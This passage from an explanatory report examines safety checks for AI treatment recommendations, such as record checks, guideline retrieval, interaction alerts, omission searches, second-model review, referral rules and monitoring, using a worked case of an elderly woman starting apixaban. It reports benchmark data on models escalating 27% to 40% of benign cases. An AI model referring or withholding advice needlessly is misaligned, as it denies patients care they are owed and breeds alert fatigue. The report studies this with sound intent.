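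The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI medical devices that need this kind of outside assessment, although these duties do not apply yet. Developers will have to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. The law does not require a doctor to sign off on each recommendation.

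A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the European device rules, because these depend on the purpose the company states for its product. If our patient's doctor pastes her case into a chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis or treatment, regulators may never have assessed the tool for that use, but he is still responsible for the prescription he signs.

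## Which other safety checks does a treatment recommendation need?

The doctor who signs our patient's prescription will catch a larger share of the model's remaining mistakes if other checks have already removed some. Most of these checks can run before he sees the plan, and one can run before the model writes it.

### Confirming the facts about the patient

Before the model generates a treatment plan, software can confirm that the prompt includes the patient's allergies, current medicines, kidney function and, where relevant, pregnancy status, and request anything missing. It has to treat a blank allergy field differently from an entry of "no known allergies", because a blank may only mean that nobody asked. Test results also need dates, since a creatinine result from three years ago is a poor guide to a 78-year-old's current kidney function.

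Medical records can be incomplete. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026) compared diagnoses in a Canadian electronic record system with those in a national database of hospital stays. Agreement was 56% for diabetes and 69% for heart failure, because the record system lacked the diagnosis for some patients. Searches for drugs by name and code also missed certain strengths of furosemide.

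AI tools can also introduce errors into patient notes. *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem* (Van Oyen, 2026) cites a May 2026 report by Ontario's Auditor General that evaluated 20 government-approved AI scribes, which write up visits from recordings. Sixty percent of them recorded a different medicine from the one the doctor had prescribed. A model that reads such a note will base its recommendation on a drug the patient isn't taking.

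In the review of Kenyan visits, Agweyu and colleagues found safety concerns in 14% of the clinicians' high-quality notes and 63% of the totally inadequate ones. This doesn't prove that fuller notes would have made patients safer, because careless clinicians may both write worse notes and choose worse treatments. The evidence for checking the facts first is indirect, since it shows that facts go missing but not how many bad plans the check would prevent.

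The check also does little to catch recorded facts that are wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes recorded allergies to drugs that patients have since taken without trouble. Such an entry can keep a patient off the best antibiotic for years.

### Looking up the guideline and the label

Retrieving the current guideline and drug label guards against the model stating a rule incorrectly or using one from an old edition. For our patient, the label shows that apixaban's dose depends on her age, weight and creatinine.

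The evidence for retrieval is encouraging but uneven. Retrieval helped AMIE much more on easy drug questions than on hard ones. The tools that did best on NOHARM use retrieval, but they also differ from general-purpose models in other ways, so it's unclear how much retrieval contributed to their results.

Ordinary software can confirm that a cited passage exists, comes from the current edition and applies in the right country, but not that it fits the patient. Retrieval also can't supply a fact that nobody entered, and it leaves the model to decide what to do when two guidelines conflict.

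### Rule-based checks and the alerts doctors ignore

Once there is a treatment plan, conventional software can check each drug and dose against a database of fixed rules. It gives the same answer every time, and a pharmacist can inspect the rule behind it. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* (2026) lists problems that such systems detect, including contraindications, duplicate drugs, known interactions and doses that are wrong for the patient's kidney function. These systems often give too little weight to frailty, the burden of treatment and the patient's preferences.

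Hospitals have used these checkers for decades, usually to show doctors alerts, and doctors dismiss most of those alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Some hospital systems have higher rates. In the Canadian records, clinicians overrode 98% of the 850,672 medication alerts they saw in 2023, and in the allergy study they overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts.

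Overriding an alert can be reasonable. For example, *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* (2026) examined warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and found that doctors often kept the drug and monitored the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%, so the override rate alone isn't enough to judge the danger.

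*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers changed what they did, but they did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That range includes both a large benefit and a moderate increase in harm, so it is still unclear whether the alerts prevent harm.

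These results are a strong argument against simply adding a language model's warnings to the pile. A hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
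| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but only about 1% of the prescriptions stopped, so the hospital could have dropped them all and still stopped nearly all the same prescriptions. The table doesn't show that doctors would have good reason to obey a reminder if it were relabeled as mandatory, because the alert levels covered different kinds of problem.

Doctors are also more likely to dismiss a warning about a drug the patient already takes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory drugs. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts when the patient had taken an anti-inflammatory before and 96% when the patient had not. Our patient has taken ibuprofen for years, so her doctor may be tempted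 to dismiss the warning. Her experience shows little about combining ibuprofen with an anticoagulant, because she took it without one.

Showing alerts only on request can reduce interruptions, and the hospital in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) did this for some types of alert. Penda Health did the opposite, replacing its advice button with an automatic signal.

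When a language model's plan breaks a safety rule, the software could send the plan back to the model for revision, noting which rule it broke. The doctor would see an alert only if the problem remained. This could spare doctors many interruptions, but it needs testing because the model might clear the alert by removing the wrong drug.

### Why deleting risky items can make a plan worse

In the heart-rhythm study, the alert gave the doctor two choices, "continue" or "cancel". Suppose our patient's doctor orders apixaban and gets a similar alert about its interaction with ibuprofen. If he cancels the order, he avoids the interaction, but she keeps taking the drug she needs less and has no protection against a stroke.

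A filter that only deletes risky recommendations can't fix omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. It also creates a new omission whenever it deletes a good recommendation by mistake.

Suppose 100 plans contain 25 severe errors, of which 20 are omissions and five are harmful recommendations. They also contain 100 correct recommendations, and leaving out any of these would be a severe error. A filter deletes four of the five harmful recommendations, but it also deletes five of the correct ones. The plans now contain 25 − 4 + 5 = 26 severe errors.

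In an example from Wu and colleagues, a filter that correctly deleted a treatment would still leave a poor plan. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wants to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next infusion more slowly, after preventive medicines. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the infusion, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Deleting the infusion from Gemini's plan would leave instructions for monitoring an infusion that isn't happening and no plan for her cancer.

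### Searching for missing actions

A check for omissions compares the plan with the patient's record to find anything the plan fails to address. The software might require one line for each active disease and current medicine, stating whether to continue, change or stop treatment. It can also prompt for monitoring, follow-up and advice on when the patient should seek help.

In one of the Kenyan visits that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, a clinician's only diagnosis for a 25-year-old woman was a runny nose. GPT-4o flagged anemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the notes. Reading the record line by line would have revealed the abnormal result, but not a disease for which nobody had ordered a test.

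Instructions in the prompt can also help, as they did for general-purpose models on NOHARM. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a Mount Sinai-led test in which brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices in 19 of 20 models. The overall rate fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, a large improvement for a few extra words, but about one choice in ten was still potentially harmful. The test also used prepared instructions rather than real patients.

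Adding everything that is missing can pad the plan with minor items, so the search should rank the omissions it finds. A missing instruction to stop ibuprofen should rank well above a missing leaflet.

### Review by a second model

A second model can check for both kinds of error at once. In the December 2025 version of NOHARM, Wu and colleagues built chains of three models, in which the later models revised the first one's plan. The five best chains scored 8.0 points higher on safety than the five best single models, and chains that combined models from different developers tended to do better.

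Some of this gain may be luck, because there are far more possible chains than models, and the top scorers in a larger group are more likely to have been lucky. Suppose 300 chains and 30 single models are all equally good, and chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of three points. The top five chains would still score about three points higher than the top five models. A hospital could avoid this by using half of the cases to choose a chain and the other half to score it.

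The revised version shows more clearly what a reviewer adds. Wu and colleagues combined three leading models in three ways: a model revised its own plan, a different model revised it, or one model merged several independent plans. The combinations did not always beat the best single model. They helped when a strong model produced the final plan, but a badly arranged combination could do worse than one model alone.

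To isolate the effect of mixing models, the researchers compared teams of the same size with the same final reviewer. Models scored 2.6 points higher on the severity-weighted F1 when they revised another model's work than when they revised their own. This is more trustworthy evidence that mixing helps, because it averages across teams instead of picking the best. The difference between this gain and the 8.0 points doesn't show how much of the larger gain was luck, because the 2.6 points measure a narrower effect on a different score.

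A reviewing model, like a reviewing doctor, helps only if it doesn't share the first model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Sharing a developer raised this rate by only about two percentage points, so using a reviewer from a different developer does little to reduce shared errors. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, which suggests that independent reviewers may become harder to find as models improve.

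*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how this overlap can weaken a vote. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If most models share a mistake, a vote discards the correct answer even when one model has it. A reviewer that reads the models' reasoning might still recognize that answer.

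Teams of models have had mixed results on medical tasks. *MedAgentBoard* (2025) found that they did not consistently beat advanced single models, and in the study of therapy conflicts by Wu, Chen and colleagues, one model working in steps did about as well as a team. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) compared teams with single models 36 times. The teams did better on the task in 23 comparisons but clearly reduced hallucination in only four and increased it in eight. All four reductions involved one model, GPT-5.4-mini. A team can therefore give better answers overall and still invent more details about the patient.

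*ConfAgents* (2025) also reports that a consultation among several models can take nearly 50 times as long as a single answer, often for a marginal gain. If one answer takes five seconds, the consultation takes about four minutes. That may be acceptable for a written referral, but it is about a third of the typical 11-minute visit in a recent trial at Penda's clinics.

### Withholding advice and referring the patient

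A system should sometimes withhold a treatment recommendation. The safest triggers for withholding one are conditions fixed in advance, such as a missing kidney test, contradictory allergy entries or a drug outside an approved list. The model's own confidence is a less reliable trigger.

Referring patients too readily is also a problem. On MedSafe-Dx, the urgency benchmark from Van Oyen's company, Cortico, the six highest-scoring models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of the serious cases and unnecessarily escalated 27% to 29% of the benign ones. An older model, GPT-5.2, also missed about 2% of serious cases but escalated 40% of benign ones, so newer models are better at telling serious cases from benign ones.

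Such referrals are less useful when few patients are seriously ill. In Cortico's test, 640 of 900 cases were serious. If a model missed 2% of those and escalated 28% of the rest, about 90% of its escalations would be correct. At a clinic where only 50 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, the same model would correctly escalate 49 of them, but it would also escalate 266 patients who didn't need it, so only about 16% of its escalations would be correct. Doctors could soon start to ignore these referrals, as they often ignore drug interaction alerts.

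A low overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate for one disease. GPT-6 Astra missed only 14 of the 640 serious cases, but 11 of those 14 were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer. The cases are synthetic, and Cortico sells software that does this kind of triage. Still, anyone setting a referral rule should check the misses for each disease.

Withholding advice can also do severe harm, so a useful referral includes who should see the patient, how soon, and what she should do in the meantime. For example, the system could tell our patient to discuss the anticoagulant with her doctor, but still advise her now to ask about replacing the ibuprofen.

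### Testing locally and monitoring after release

Agweyu and colleagues note that the World Health Organization calls for AI tools to be evaluated in real-world conditions, in the place where they will be used, before they are deployed at scale. A test set from Boston would not have revealed GPT-4o's trouble with Kenyan abbreviations or Nairobi's altitude.

A clinic can draw past cases at random from its own records and leave the abbreviations and gaps in place. Local clinicians should write down the acceptable actions before they see the model's answers. They can then add rare but dangerous situations and pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant detail.

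A small sample can miss rare errors even when the model gets every case right, as in the Utah pilots. Ruling out a severe error rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 random cases with no severe errors.

Rare harms are also hard to detect in trials. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 randomized trial of Penda's tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Reviewers more often rated the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favor (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have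 required more than 100,000 patients.

Monitoring therefore has to continue after release. For each recommendation, the clinic should keep:

- the version of the model and its instructions
- the patient information and guideline passages it received
- the result of every automatic check, including any changes to the plan
- what the clinician saw, and what she prescribed
- what happened to the patient afterward, as far as anyone can find out

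Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether a wrong dose came from the model, an outdated guideline or a missing patient weight. The record should include what each clinician saw, because a configuration error in the trial temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

A clinic also needs to audit both the visits that triggered alerts and a broader sample of visits. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 visits with red alerts and judged the clinician's response to the advice unjustified in 71.6% of them. This audit can help improve how clinicians use alerts, but it can't reveal a dangerous plan that triggered no alert. The earlier Kenyan review sampled visits with and without apparent problems, so it could find omissions that the software had missed.

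Safety checks can also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert about checking a patient's home medicines on admission to the hospital that also appeared by mistake when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Staff should rerun the local test cases whenever the model, the drug database or a guideline changes.

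### A faulty plan for the 78-year-old woman

Our patient weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL. Her record contains an old note recommending aspirin for atrial fibrillation but omits the ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket and her fear of bleeding. A model without checks writes, "Start apixaban 2.5 mg twice a day, add low-dose aspirin and continue other medicines."

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
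|---|---|---|
| Confirming the facts | The ibuprofen, if someone asks what she buys without a prescription | Her fear of bleeding, which is not on the list of required facts |
| Guideline and label | The outdated aspirin advice and the rule for apixaban's dose | A mistake in applying the rule to her |
| Rule-based check | The dose, which should be 5 mg, and the interactions with aspirin and ibuprofen | How she will control her pain without ibuprofen |
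| Search for missing actions | The lack of a repeat kidney test and of another painkiller | Anything absent from both the record and the search |
| Second model | The need to halve the dose when she turns 80, if her kidneys are no better | Errors it shares with the first model |
| Withholding and referral | A decision about apixaban that depends on her wishes | What those wishes are |
| Monitoring | Other patients on half doses who don't meet two of the label's conditions | The error in time to help the first patient affected |

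The order of the checks matters because if nobody first asks about the ibuprofen, the interaction checker can flag only the aspirin, and the second model reviews the same incomplete record.

If every check works, the plan is to stop the aspirin, replace the ibuprofen with paracetamol or a gel, and, if she agrees, give her apixaban at 5 mg twice a day with a repeat kidney test. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, she should now take apixaban unless she considers a bleed more than 3.3 times as bad as a stroke. While she was on ibuprofen, that limit was about 2.2.

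Her doctor still has to ask how much she fears a bleed compared with a stroke. If she fears a bleed four times as much, the answer is still no. He also has to ask whether she can manage without ibuprofen, because the plan assumes she isn't taking it, and she may buy it from the supermarket again if paracetamol and the gel don't help.
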